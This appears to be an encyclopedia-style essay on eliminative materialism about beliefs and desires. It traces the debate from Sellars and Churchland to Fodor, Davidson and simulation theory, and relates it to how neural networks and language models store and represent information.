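# Eliminativism about Beliefs and Desires in the Light of Neural Networks

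## Beliefs, desires and neural networks: what is in dispute

Eliminativism about beliefs and desires is the view in the philosophy of mind that beliefs and desires do not exist, and that talk of them belongs to a false common-sense theory which a mature science of the mind will drop. Paul Churchland argued for it in 1981 and Stephen Stich in 1983, though Stich later moderated his view. Around 1990 the position gained support from artificial neural networks, which spread what they learn over all their connections and seem to have no separate part that could store a single belief. Large language models are networks of the same broad family, and researchers can inspect and alter their internal workings in ways that are impossible with a living brain, so part of the dispute can now be tested by experiment.

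### An ordinary explanation

A woman takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Nobody needs training to give or follow this explanation. It also supports predictions, such as that she would have left the umbrella at home if she had expected sunshine.

Philosophers call this everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by what they believe, want, hope and fear *folk psychology*. Eliminativists, and many of their opponents, treat it as a theory with its own rough laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives an example: someone who wants X, and believes that the best way to get X is to do Y, will tend to do Y, barring certain conditions. If X is staying dry and Y is carrying an umbrella, this law explains the woman's behaviour.

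Her belief and her desire are both *propositional attitudes*, mental states directed at something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their standard form as "S A that P", where S is a person, A an attitude and P a sentence. The sentence expresses a proposition, which is the attitude's *content*. "It will rain" and "Es wird regnen" express the same proposition. The woman believes that it will rain, a farmer may hope that it will, and someone running an outdoor wedding may fear that it will. "She wanted to stay dry" fits the form when reworded as "She desired that she stay dry".

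Belief and desire differ in how they can fail. A woman who believes it will rain and wants to stay dry is mistaken if the sun shines all day. If she gets soaked, her desire is unsatisfied, but she made no mistake in having it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* also uses it to sort other attitudes, grouping suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire.

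Beliefs and desires produce behaviour only in combination. The belief that it will rain leads someone to take an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep water off and dislike getting wet. For that reason nobody has managed to define a belief by listing the behaviour it produces. Many philosophers instead define it by its whole set of typical causes and effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four that come up often. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that it is red. Someone who believes Q, and believes that if Q then P, typically comes to believe P. The belief that an action will bring about something one wants typically causes an intention to act. A person who believes P will typically assert it when speaking sincerely. Anyone looking for beliefs in a machine needs a list like this, and has to decide how many of these causes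 and effects a state must have to count as a belief.

The distinction between occurrent and dispositional beliefs also matters for networks. When the woman looks at the clouds and judges that it will rain, her belief is *occurrent*, meaning that it is active now. Her belief that umbrellas keep water off has probably not crossed her mind in years, but it is just as necessary to the explanation. That belief is *dispositional*, meaning that she holds it even while she is not using it. Most beliefs are dispositional at any given moment. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, add a further class of tacit beliefs, which a person has never considered but would agree to at once. For example, the woman presumably never stored the fact that her umbrella weighs less than a piano. So even someone firmly convinced that beliefs exist should not expect to find one stored item for each thing a person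 can be said to believe.

### Four verdicts

A finished science of the brain could treat these states in roughly four ways.

Beliefs and desires might reduce to something physical, as temperature did. The temperature of a gas turned out to be the average energy of its moving molecules, and physicists still accepted that temperature was real. If beliefs reduce in the same way, believing that it will rain is the same thing as being in a certain kind of brain state.

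Beliefs might also be real at a higher level of description without matching any single kind of physical state. A hard drive can use magnetic tape or lasers, and it is a hard drive because of what it does for the computer. Functionalists similarly hold that a state is a belief if it has the right causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Daniel Dennett requires less than most functionalists. He holds that a system believes something if crediting it with the belief captures a pattern in its behaviour that a purely physical description would miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs, on this view, to the equator. It is true that some countries lie on the equator and others do not, even though the equator is not a physical line on the ground.

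Beliefs might instead be useful fictions. Fictionalists compare attributing a belief to telling a story, which can be worth doing even if the story isn't literally true.

Eliminativists hold that there are no beliefs or desires, just as there are no witches and no phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning released. People once used witches and phlogiston to explain real events, but neither word turned out to refer to anything.

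These verdicts overlap. A philosopher can deny that beliefs exist and still recommend talking about them, which makes fictionalism and eliminativism much the same position. A milder eliminativism rejects only the category. Weeds exist, but botany has no use for the class, because a plant is a weed only if somebody does not want it there. Similarly, the word "belief" could refer to something real each time it is used, yet group together things that a science ought to keep apart. Paul Griffiths argued this about emotion in 1997, on the ground that automatic fear and thought-laden jealousy almost certainly depend on different mechanisms.

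Reduction differs from elimination in how much of the old description the new theory can keep. Physicists revised nearly everything people thought about light and then identified it with a form of electromagnetic radiation. Doctors found nothing in schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome that anyone could sensibly identify with a demon. Beliefs would have to be either reduced or eliminated. In the 1990s, whether there is any fact about how much of the old description must survive became a separate dispute about how mental words refer.

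### How a neural network works

A neural network consists of many small computing units joined by connections. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, sums the results with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

With inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −0.6 and no bias, the total is 0.5. One common choice of *f* leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this unit outputs 0.5. This output, called the unit's *activation*, then serves as an input to other units. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay fixed after training.

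The design began as a simplified picture of nerve cells. *Connectionism* is the research programme that models cognition with such networks. The units stand for neurons, and the weights stand for the effects of the synapses between them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Connectionism"). Philosophers became interested in connectionism because it offered an alternative to the view that the mind is something like a digital computer that processes a symbolic language.

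A language model acquires its weights by learning to predict text, rather than having them set by hand. In Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), an example model is given the fragment "so long and thanks for" and assigns a probability to every possible next word, such as 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the". During training, the true next word is known. The learning procedure calculates which small change to each weight would have made that word more probable, adjusts the weights accordingly, and moves on to the next word. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, has 405 billion weights and biases and was trained this way on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

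A network picks up factual knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. To predict well after "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is", it has to learn that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions carried out, on pairs of responses where people or another model preferred one, and on problems with checkable answers. The last two stages favour better outputs over worse ones, so they bear most directly on whether a network could have anything like a desire.

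Current language models are *transformers*, an architecture from 2017. A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that training has fitted to the way the token is used. The embeddings then go through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens there in terms of a *residual stream*. Each token has one running vector. Every layer takes its input from that vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. After *n* layers the vector is simply a sum:

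residual stream = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer *n*

This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. What one layer adds to the vector remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels that addition.

Each block contains attention layers and feedforward layers. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. This is useful because a word's meaning can depend on other words. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken, but if "tired" were replaced with "wide", "it" would mean the road. An attention layer computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then adds a relevance-weighted sum of information from the earlier tokens to the current vector. Feedforward layers process each token's vector separately. At the top of the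 stack, the network converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Given "The forecast was for storms, so she took her", attention can carry information about storms into the vector at "her", which makes "umbrella" likely.

This suggests an obvious location for each sort of belief, if a network has beliefs at all. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, assigns occurrent attitudes to the activations and dispositional ones to the weights. A judgment about today's weather would be a temporary pattern in the residual stream. The standing belief that Paris is the capital of France would have to be stored somewhere in the billions of weights, whether or not anyone is asking about France.

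### Local and distributed representation

Finding a belief or desire in a neural network is hard because of how networks store information. In a *local* representation, each item has its own unit or connection. In a *distributed* representation, each item is spread over many units, and each unit also serves many other items. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* includes both features in its definition. The sharing causes the difficulty, because an item spread over a thousand units that served nothing else would still have units of its own. Weights are shared too, and *Distributed vs. local representation* notes that in a standard feedforward network, one set of weights represents many associations between inputs and outputs at once.

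A representation can be spread over many units and still be a single, well-defined vector in the space those units make up. In a toy example from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, the vector [2.0, −0.3] stands for "dogs" and [0.6, 1.8] for "jump". Their sum, [2.6, 1.5], represents "dogs jump". Both words contribute to each number in the sum, but each word still contributes a definite direction. Distribution alone therefore does not settle whether a network has separate beliefs. The best-known argument that it has none, from 1990, relies on the stronger claim that folk psychology requires beliefs to be discrete, meaningful and separately active causes, and that nothing in such a network meets these conditions.

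Simple addition, however, gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector, and a creature that confused the two could not be said to believe either. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested a richer scheme, in which the network combines a vector for each word with a vector for its role, such as subject or object, before adding the results. They fitted an equation of this form to the internal vectors of seven language models. In one model, studied at length across arithmetic, logic, code and language, they could replace the model's own vectors with the equation's with little change in behaviour. They could also edit a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model continued as if the lawyer were the clever one.

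That is good evidence against the idea that distributed vectors must lack sentence-like structure. It is weaker evidence of belief, because the structure is in the activations for a sentence that someone has just supplied, and a system can represent who helped whom without taking it to be true. Chalmers makes the general point that we can know which concepts are active without knowing the proposition, since "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" share the same concepts. He adds that even if we know the proposition, we may not know whether the system believes it, wants it or is only supposing it.

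### Two questions about networks

The dispute over neural networks involves two questions. The first is whether networks show that belief and desire are the wrong categories for describing how minds work. The second is whether some states of the networks themselves do enough of what folk psychology says beliefs and desires do to count as belief-like or desire-like. Finding such states would be a *vindication*, at least for those systems.

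The answer to the question about vindication depends heavily on the account of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of accounts allow that language agents, which are systems built around a language model, have beliefs and desires. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also treats belief and desire as fairly undemanding notions, but still requires an internal state that can be true or false and that plays the standard causal role. Behaviour alone supports a more modest claim. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that attributing beliefs to early models was often not much use because they were too incoherent, but that highly capable models are coherent enough for such attributions to predict their outputs well. It grants that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

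An eliminativist who argues from "networks contain no beliefs" to "people have no beliefs" needs the premise that brains work in a similar way. An opponent doesn't need that premise to refute the claim that distributed storage rules out separate belief-like states. A single network with thoroughly distributed storage that contained such states would be a counterexample, although it would not show that people have them.

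The premise about brains was easier to assume when connectionists offered their networks as simplified models of the brain. Jurafsky and Martin write that language-processing networks are now called "neural" only for historical reasons. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point to a difference in experience between models and people. They note that a model that has learned about the world from text alone has never seen a transparent bag, and may fail to infer that a person holding one can see what is in it. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) surveys a similar dispute among linguists. Some refuse to count language models as explanations of human language, partly because the models, unlike infants, learn "impossible" languages, with structures found in no natural language, as easily as real ones. Others reply that a scientific model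 need not match its target in every respect.

The eliminativist can concede most of these differences. The argument requires that brains store many memories in the same overlapping set of synapses, with no separable part for each memory, but it does not require brains to learn from text or contain attention layers. Evidence that brains store memories this way has to come from neuroscience.

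## 1956 to 1981: the case that folk psychology is a failing theory

Well before they could point to neural networks, philosophers argued that beliefs might not exist. Their case began with the idea that folk psychology is a theory that people invented and that could therefore be wrong.

### From Jones to Rorty

In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, told a story about how people might have acquired the idea of a thought. He imagined ancestors who think, and who can talk about physical objects, one another's behaviour and what remarks mean, but who have no concept of a thought as something that goes on inside a person. Then a man named Jones notices that people often behave intelligently while silent. To explain this, he supposes that something like speech goes on inside them, and that their spoken remarks are its end product. The others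 learn his theory and apply it by watching how people behave. With practice they learn to report their own thoughts without checking their own behaviour first.

In this story, thoughts are like molecules in that theorists posited both to explain what everyone could already observe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* calls the resulting account of thinking proto-functionalist. On this account, introspection is a trained habit of applying Jones's theory to oneself, so the fact that people report their thoughts easily does not prove that the theory is right.

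Sellars believed that folk psychology was right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that others were less sure. Paul Feyerabend held in 1963 that common-sense mental notions are of something non-physical, so any form of materialism implies that they refer to nothing. W. V. O. Quine had asked in 1960 why anyone should add mental states to the bodily states that exist anyway, but he saw no real difference between identifying pain with a bodily state and denying that pain exists while accepting the bodily state. Richard Rorty's "disappearance" theory of 1965 seemed to claim both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. In 1972 William Lycan and George Pappas argued that a philosopher cannot hold both claims, because if sensations are brain processes then they exist, and the view is ordinary reductive materialism.

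Much of this argument was about sensations such as pain. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) turned to beliefs and desires, which by then seemed to many philosophers the hardest part of the mind to reduce or eliminate.

### Laws about belief and laws about mass

Churchland starts from the premise that folk psychology is an empirical theory. He argues that it does badly by scientific standards, and that its categories are therefore unlikely to reduce to those of neuroscience. He concludes that it is a serious candidate for elimination. This is weaker than his opening thesis, that a completed neuroscience will eventually displace beliefs and desires. He grants that his evidence supports only taking that possibility seriously.

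To show that folk psychology is a theory, he compares propositional attitudes with what he calls *numerical attitudes*. Physicists use expressions such as "has a mass of *n*" and "has a velocity of *n*". Each becomes a complete predicate, an expression that is true of some objects and false of others, once someone puts a number in place of *n*. Physicists can also generalise over all the numbers at once:

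for every *x*, *f* and *m*: if *x* has a mass of *m*, and a net force of *f* acts on *x*, then *x* accelerates at *f*/*m*

A force of 10 newtons on a mass of 2 kilograms gives an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. The law covers every other pair of values too, because it relies on a relation between numbers, namely division.

"Believes that *p*" works in the same way, except that a proposition takes the place of the number. One of Churchland's laws is:

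for every *x*, *p* and *q*: if *x* believes that *p*, and *x* believes that if *p* then *q*, then, barring confusion, distraction and so on, *x* believes that *q*

Let *x* be the woman with the umbrella, *p* the proposition that a storm is coming, and *q* the proposition that she will need her umbrella. If she believes both that a storm is coming and that she will need her umbrella if one is coming, the law predicts that she believes she will need it. The law also applies to a chess player or a juror, because it relies on a logical relation that holds whatever the propositions are about. Churchland gives similar laws for other attitudes, such as that anyone who fears that *p* desires that *p* not be the case.

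Physics has exception clauses like this one too. Churchland points out that the classical gas law holds only when pressure and density are not very high. The comparison makes folk psychology look a little better than it is, because a physicist can measure pressure and density, whereas "confusion, distraction and so on" is an open-ended list stated in psychological terms. Still, the parallel is close enough to support his point that the generalisations of folk psychology could be false. Philosophers later disputed whether those generalisations amount to a theory at all.

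### What folk psychology leaves unexplained

Churchland lists many phenomena that beliefs and desires do little to explain, including mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, and why people spend a third of their lives asleep. Beliefs and desires also do not explain how a fielder catches a fly ball on the run, how the brain constructs a three-dimensional image from two flat ones, or how people retrieve the relevant memory so fast.

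He also has a separate argument about learning. If learning consists in storing and manipulating propositional attitudes, nobody can learn anything without already being able to do that. But children have to acquire the skill of forming and managing a rich set of beliefs, so some more basic process must explain how they do it. Infants and animals, which learn without language, presumably rely on that process all the time. One possible reply is that thought has a language-like medium from birth, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor held in 1975.

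Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, reply that cognitive psychologists have developed detailed theories of perception, memory and learning using concepts that recognisably descend from belief and desire, so the folk concepts can explain more than everyday use suggests. They also object to deciding in advance what a theory must cover. Early students of optics, for example, were pressed to explain facts that belong to the physiology and psychology of vision, and their theories suffered for it. Critics of Lavoisier's chemistry complained that it explained how metals form compounds but not why they are shiny. Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, similarly finds it plausible that folk psychology was never meant to explain learning.

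This is convincing for sleep and for catching balls, which people never tried to explain by beliefs. It is less convincing for memory and some mental illness. By ordinary standards, a delusion is a belief, and folk psychology explains little about why a person keeps it against all the evidence. But a theory can be incomplete on its own subject and still be true in what it does say. Churchland takes the failures to show that folk psychology is superficial, and he accepts that they do not yet show it to be false.

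### Twenty-five centuries without progress

The range of things that people explain by beliefs and desires has shrunk. Churchland recalls that people once attributed anger to the wind and jealousy to the moon, and meant it literally enough to offer sacrifices. They restricted such explanations to human beings and the higher animals only in the last two or three thousand years. He thinks that even there, people today explain behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did.

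He calls folk psychology a stagnant or degenerating research programme, a term from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. A *research programme* has a hard core of assumptions that its followers will not give up, and a set of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, at least some of which come true. It is degenerating if they only patch up known failures. Astronomers made a progressive adjustment when Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit. They kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations put it.

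The hard core of folk psychology would be that people do what they believe will get them what they want. If a woman leaves her umbrella at home on a wet day, people suppose that she missed the forecast or was in a hurry rather than doubt that principle. Such guesses are often right and easy to check by asking her, but people have made them for millennia and added little to the principle. Churchland allows that a perfect theory would not need to change, but he finds the lack of change suspicious in a theory that leaves so much unexplained.

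Horgan and Woodward doubt that folk psychology has stayed the same. They conjecture that Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to explain behaviour by lasting character traits, as Jane Austen does, while people in the twentieth century appealed more to circumstances. People also became more willing to appeal to unconscious beliefs and motives. These are real changes, but they affect which beliefs and motives people attribute more than they affect the laws connecting beliefs and motives with action.

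A stronger reply comes from scientific psychology. Horgan and Woodward cite cognitive dissonance theory, according to which people who notice a conflict among their attitudes tend to change one of them to remove it. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either 1 dollar or 20 dollars to tell someone that a dull task was interesting. The students paid 1 dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid 20. The explanation is that a dollar was too little to justify the lie, so they came to believe it. The psychologists derived this surprising prediction from a theory about beliefs. Horgan and Woodward argue that rejecting such theories because ordinary folk psychology has not advanced would be like rejecting a physics of forces because ordinary notions of pushing and pulling have not advanced.

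They also question whether progress is the right test for everyday use. A detective who explains a murder applies causal knowledge without trying to discover new laws. People have judged for thousands of years that a rock broke a pot or that a camel died for lack of water, and such judgments are still true. Churchland could reply that folk physics also taught, wrongly, that moving objects come to rest unless something pushes them and that the sky turns round the earth every day. So the age of a folk theory is poor evidence either way, and particular explanations can survive even when the general theory behind them is badly wrong.

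### Does decision theory continue the folk theory or replace it?

Decision theory is a mathematical account of rational choice that puts numbers on both beliefs and desires. In place of believing or not believing that it will rain, a person has a degree of belief between 0 and 1. In place of wanting or not wanting to stay dry, the person assigns each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much they value it. Suppose that the woman gives rain a probability of 0.3, and that staying dry with her hands free is worth 10 to her, carrying an umbrella 8 and getting soaked 0. Then:

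expected utility of leaving it = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

expected utility of taking it = 8

Her best choice is to take it, and that would change only if the chance of rain fell below 0.2. Ordinary folk psychology provides no way to derive such a threshold.

The theory also corrects the folk laws. If someone is 90 per cent sure that *p*, and 90 per cent sure that either *p* is false or *q* is true, then consistency requires them to be at least 80 per cent sure that *q*. Each further uncertain premise can lower that minimum by another 10 points, so with ten such premises it can reach zero. Churchland's law about inferring *q* is therefore only roughly true, even of a consistent thinker who is neither confused nor distracted. Physicists similarly kept temperature as a quantity but revised what people thought about it. By Lakatos's standard this looks like progress on the folk theory, because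 the core remains and the predictions are sharper. Many of those predictions fail because people systematically depart from maximizing expected utility. But prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to account for these departures, still explains choices by how people value outcomes and weigh their chances.

An eliminativist can reply that decision theory has replaced all-or-nothing belief with something different that is still called belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a middle position, revisionary materialism, which expects science to keep some parts of folk psychology and drop others. Decision theory fits this position better than it fits outright elimination. However, researchers typically infer degrees of belief and utilities from people's choices, which leaves open what in the brain corresponds to them.

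Bayesian models of how people infer others' beliefs and desires give weaker support for folk psychology. In a 2017 study by Chris Baker and colleagues, people watched an animated student look for lunch on a campus. In one case the student walked past one food truck to see what was parked behind a building, found a second truck there, and went back to the first. Viewers inferred that the student had wanted a third truck and had thought it might be behind the building. The researchers' model produced similar inferences by calculating which beliefs and desires would make the student's path most probable. This is progress in explaining how people attribute beliefs, but it doesn't show that the attributions are true, just as an accurate model of how villagers identified witches wouldn't show that witches existed.

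### The poor fit with neuroscience

Churchland thinks folk psychology may do worst of all at fitting with the rest of science. Scientists can give a connected account of human beings that runs from particle physics through chemistry and evolution to neuroscience, and parts of it already describe sensory input and the control of movement. Beliefs and desires have no place in that account. He compares folk psychology's position to that of alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape.

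Patricia Churchland made the mismatch more specific in *Neurophilosophy* (1986). The belief that the president dislikes terrorists and the belief that terrorists dislike the president seem to have the same parts in a different arrangement, as the two sentences do. But the brain has firing neurons and spreading activation, and she found it hard to see anything there with the structure of a sentence. *Eliminativní materialismus, lidová psychologie a jazyk myšlení* (Dražil 2020), a Czech survey of the Churchlands' work, also describes her argument from animals. Orangutans make umbrellas out of leaves, and an octopus can open a jar for food. If thinking means operating on inner sentences, either the octopus has a private language or it is not thinking.

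Zenon Pylyshyn replied that examining neurons would not reveal inner sentences, just as examining a computer's circuits does not reveal a program's symbols. The role-binding vectors that McCoy and colleagues found in language models illustrate this, since they cannot be detected in any single unit. Clark answers that folk psychology does not need inner sentences. People use sentences to describe geology and cooking without supposing that rocks or soups have a grammatical structure. Dražil agrees with Clark that evidence against sentences in the head does not show that there are no beliefs. That seems right, so Patricia Churchland's objection counts more heavily against Fodor's language of thought than against belief.

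Paul Churchland's broader charge is that beliefs will not reduce to anything in neuroscience. Horgan and Woodward largely agree. In an ideal reduction, bridge laws match the terms of the old theory with terms of the new one, and the old principles then follow from the new theory. They think folk psychology is unlikely to reduce in this way, but they deny that this would show that beliefs do not exist. Donald Davidson had argued that each particular mental event is identical with some neural event, although no laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of neural event. One person's belief that it will rain could then be a quite different sort of brain state from another person's, and both beliefs would still be real and have their usual effects. Churchland does not discuss this view, and his argument is incomplete without an answer to it. But Davidson's view shows only how beliefs could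 exist without reducing to neuroscience, and a defender of beliefs still needs a reason to think that they do exist.

### The alchemist's defence

Churchland answered the functionalists, who hold that beliefs need not reduce to neuroscience. He imagines alchemy lasting long enough to compete with the chemistry of Lavoisier and Dalton. On one version of alchemy, four spirits named mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac give substances their properties. The spirit mercury makes metals shiny and able to melt. Atomic chemistry sorts substances quite differently, so the sensible course is to drop the spirits.

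An alchemist then objects that chemists have misunderstood the theory. Being "ensouled by mercury" means being in a functional state that disposes a substance to reflect light, liquefy under heat and unite with other matter in the same state. Different materials can be in that state, so the alchemist concludes that no discovery about atoms can count against the theory. The alchemist also claims to know how to make gold, provided that anything with enough of gold's outward properties counts as gold.

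Churchland regards this defence as a smokescreen, and he suspects functionalists of defending belief in the same way. The same defence could rescue phlogiston or the four humours of medieval medicine, so it cannot show that a theory is any good. He does not dispute that what matters about a mind is its abstract organisation, but he denies that folk psychology describes that organisation correctly.

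The parody succeeds against anyone who thinks that an abstract theory is safe from refutation. A functional theory can still be false of particular things. Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, observe that folk psychology is radically mistaken about the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs because it does not satisfy the theory. They argue that people do satisfy it, and that the evidence for this is unusually strong because the theory is purely functional. But an alchemist could also point out that shiny, meltable things exist, so the test is whether the functional description helps anyone predict anything further. Churchland remarks that alchemists owed what control they had mostly to skills they learned as apprentices, and little to the theory of spirits. Defenders of folk psychology have to show that the theory of beliefs and desires contributes more to prediction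 and control than the theory of spirits did.

### Predictive success

Patricia Kitcher in 1984 and Fodor in 1987 argued that people predict one another constantly and with great success, and that the best explanation of this success is that folk psychology is roughly true. In one of Fodor's examples, a stranger phones him in New York from Arizona and invites him to lecture the following Tuesday. Fodor agrees and says which flight he will take. Days later, he lands in Arizona and the stranger is at the airport to meet him. Nobody could have predicted this meeting from a description of the two men's neurons, but a few words on the phone were enough, because each man could work out what the other believed and wanted.

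Fodor added that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". This is a reason to want the theory to be true, and perhaps to demand strong evidence before giving it up, but it is not evidence for it. Churchland similarly warns that folk psychology's place in daily life gives it far more inertia than its merits as a theory justify.

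The Churchlands answer the argument from success by saying that false theories often look successful. People overlook the failures of a familiar theory, especially when they have no alternative to compare it with, as believers in phlogiston and vital spirits did. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses even though they wrongly thought that the heavens turned round the earth. Their successors gave up the turning spheres but kept the planets. Fodor's airport meeting is good evidence that folk psychology tracks some real pattern in what people do, but it does not settle whether beliefs and desires are more like the planets, which exist, or the spheres, which do not.

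A rival theory that predicted people's behaviour better would help to settle whether folk psychology is failing, but Churchland had none in 1981. He offered speculative sketches that he admitted lacked substance. In one, a future neuroscience describes mental activity as complex shapes moving through a space of four or five dimensions, and a confidently asserted sentence is only a one-dimensional projection of such a shape.

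## 1981 to 1994: two attempts to rule elimination out in advance

Some defenders of belief argued that no finding about brains or networks could show that beliefs do not exist. One argument was that folk psychology is not a theory and so cannot be a false theory. Another was that anyone who denies that beliefs exist must have at least one belief.

### Rules for thinking well

Churchland's comparison between laws about belief and laws about mass leaves out a difference. If a body fails to accelerate at *f*/*m*, physicists suspect the law or the measurements. But if a woman believes that a storm is coming, and that she will need her umbrella if a storm comes, yet doesn't conclude that she will need it, people fault her reasoning. The law about belief describes what she ought to conclude as well as what she probably will.

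Donald Davidson argued from 1970 onwards that such norms are part of what it is to have beliefs. An interpreter has to assume that a stranger is mostly consistent and mostly right about her surroundings, because otherwise nothing would settle which beliefs to attribute to her. Dennett applied a similar idea to prediction. One predicts a chess computer's move by working out which move it ought to make if it wants to win. On this approach, the principle that people tend to draw the conclusions they should is not a hypothesis that psychologists could refute.

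Churchland replied in 1981 that folk laws are descriptions, even though people value the patterns of thought they describe. Folk laws rely on logical relations between propositions, and people use logic to assess reasoning. But the gas laws similarly rely on arithmetical relations between numbers, and nobody thinks gases ought to obey those laws. Churchland also expected a better theory of the brain to bring better standards for judging thinkers.

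Davidson's view leaves room for elimination in any case. If a creature has to be mostly rational to have beliefs, then a creature that isn't has none, and only observation can show which creatures qualify. The evidence would be about behaviour, so a defender could still say that discoveries about the brain's inner workings don't matter. But Davidson had argued in 1963 that the reasons that explain an action also cause it. Suppose the woman believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, but takes the umbrella only because she promised to return it to a friend. Her belief about the rain would have justified taking it, but according to Davidson it doesn't explain why she did, because it didn't cause her action. If he is right, everyday explanations include causal claims, which can be false. Dennett's account requires less than a separate inner cause, and it needs its own defence.

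### A practice with other jobs

Another group of philosophers, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle, objected that people do not talk about beliefs and desires mainly to predict behaviour. Kathleen Wilkes was a prominent member of this group. According to *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft 1994), they held that the basic function of such talk is to warn, promise, congratulate and do many other things that keep relations between people smooth.

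People do use folk psychology for these jobs, but most of the jobs depend on claims about minds. A warning works only if the hearer comes to believe there is danger. A court that convicts someone of murder claims that the defendant intended to kill or do serious harm. If nobody has ever intended anything, every such verdict is mistaken, however useful it may be to give verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that cherubs presumably don't belong to any quasi-scientific theory either, and that this is no reason to think they might exist.

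Neuroscience could not eliminate beliefs if they existed only because of a practice, as money does. A piece of paper is money because people treat it as money, and no chemist could discover that it isn't. But people don't treat belief as a status they confer on one another. They think that someone can hold a belief that nobody ever attributes to them, and that a whole community can be wrong about what someone believes.

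Crispin Wright's *Eliminative Materialism: Going Concern or Passing Fancy?* (1993) posed a dilemma for the practice view. Wright was replying to Barbara Hannan, who had argued that folk psychology is not an empirical theory and that nobody has any idea how to do without it. He argues that if everyday explanations are meant to describe the real causes of behaviour, folk psychology is a theory, and evidence can count against it. If they are not, it is hard to see how they describe anything real, and beliefs look like a useful fiction. Being unable to do without the concepts does not show that beliefs are real, because people may also be unable to do without moral judgments, and philosophers still dispute whether there are moral facts.

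The dilemma assumes that beliefs are real only if they cause behaviour. A philosopher who thinks beliefs are patterns in behaviour would reject that assumption. Even so, Wright's argument shows that denying that folk psychology is a theory is a risky way to defend beliefs.

### Prediction by simulation

Robert Gordon, in 1986, and Alvin Goldman, in 1989, suggested that people can predict what others will do without a theory of the mind. To predict whether the woman will take her umbrella, a neighbour imagines having heard the same forecast and disliking rain as much as she does. He feeds these pretend beliefs and desires into his own decision-making, but does not act on the result. If the result is a decision to take the umbrella, he predicts that she will take it. He will be right if he has imagined her beliefs and desires correctly and her decision-making works much like his own. This proposal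 is called *simulation theory*. The opposing view, that people apply a body of generalisations about minds, is called the *theory-theory*.

Both sides appealed to experiments with children. In a typical false-belief task, a puppet puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and someone else moves the chocolate to a drawer. Most three-year-olds say that the puppet will look in the drawer. Gordon took such errors to suggest that young children attribute their own knowledge to others, as they might if they simulate other people but have not learned to adjust for differences. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued instead that children pass through stages like those of someone developing a theory. Children also seem to attribute beliefs to themselves in the same way as to others. After finding pencils in a sweet box, many three-year-olds say that they had expected pencils all along. This fits the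 theory-theory better, since a child should not need to simulate herself to report what she thought a minute ago.

Stich and Shaun Nichols did not accept simulation theory, but in 1992 they thought it would defeat eliminativism if it were true. Eliminativists say the theory behind our everyday explanations is radically false, but if simulation theory is right, there is no such theory to be false.

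### The mechanism and the platitudes

Stich soon changed his mind, after Ian Ravenscroft persuaded him that the argument involves confusing two things called folk psychology. Stich and Ravenscroft begin by listing several abilities. People describe one another's beliefs, use them to explain actions, and predict what others will do. They also anticipate behaviour without saying anything, as when a baseball umpire throws out a star player and spectators look at once towards the team's hot-tempered manager. And they recognise some generalisations as obvious, such as that someone who believes all scorpions are poisonous, and learns that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that Henry's pet is poisonous. The philosopher David Lewis called such generalisations *platitudes*.

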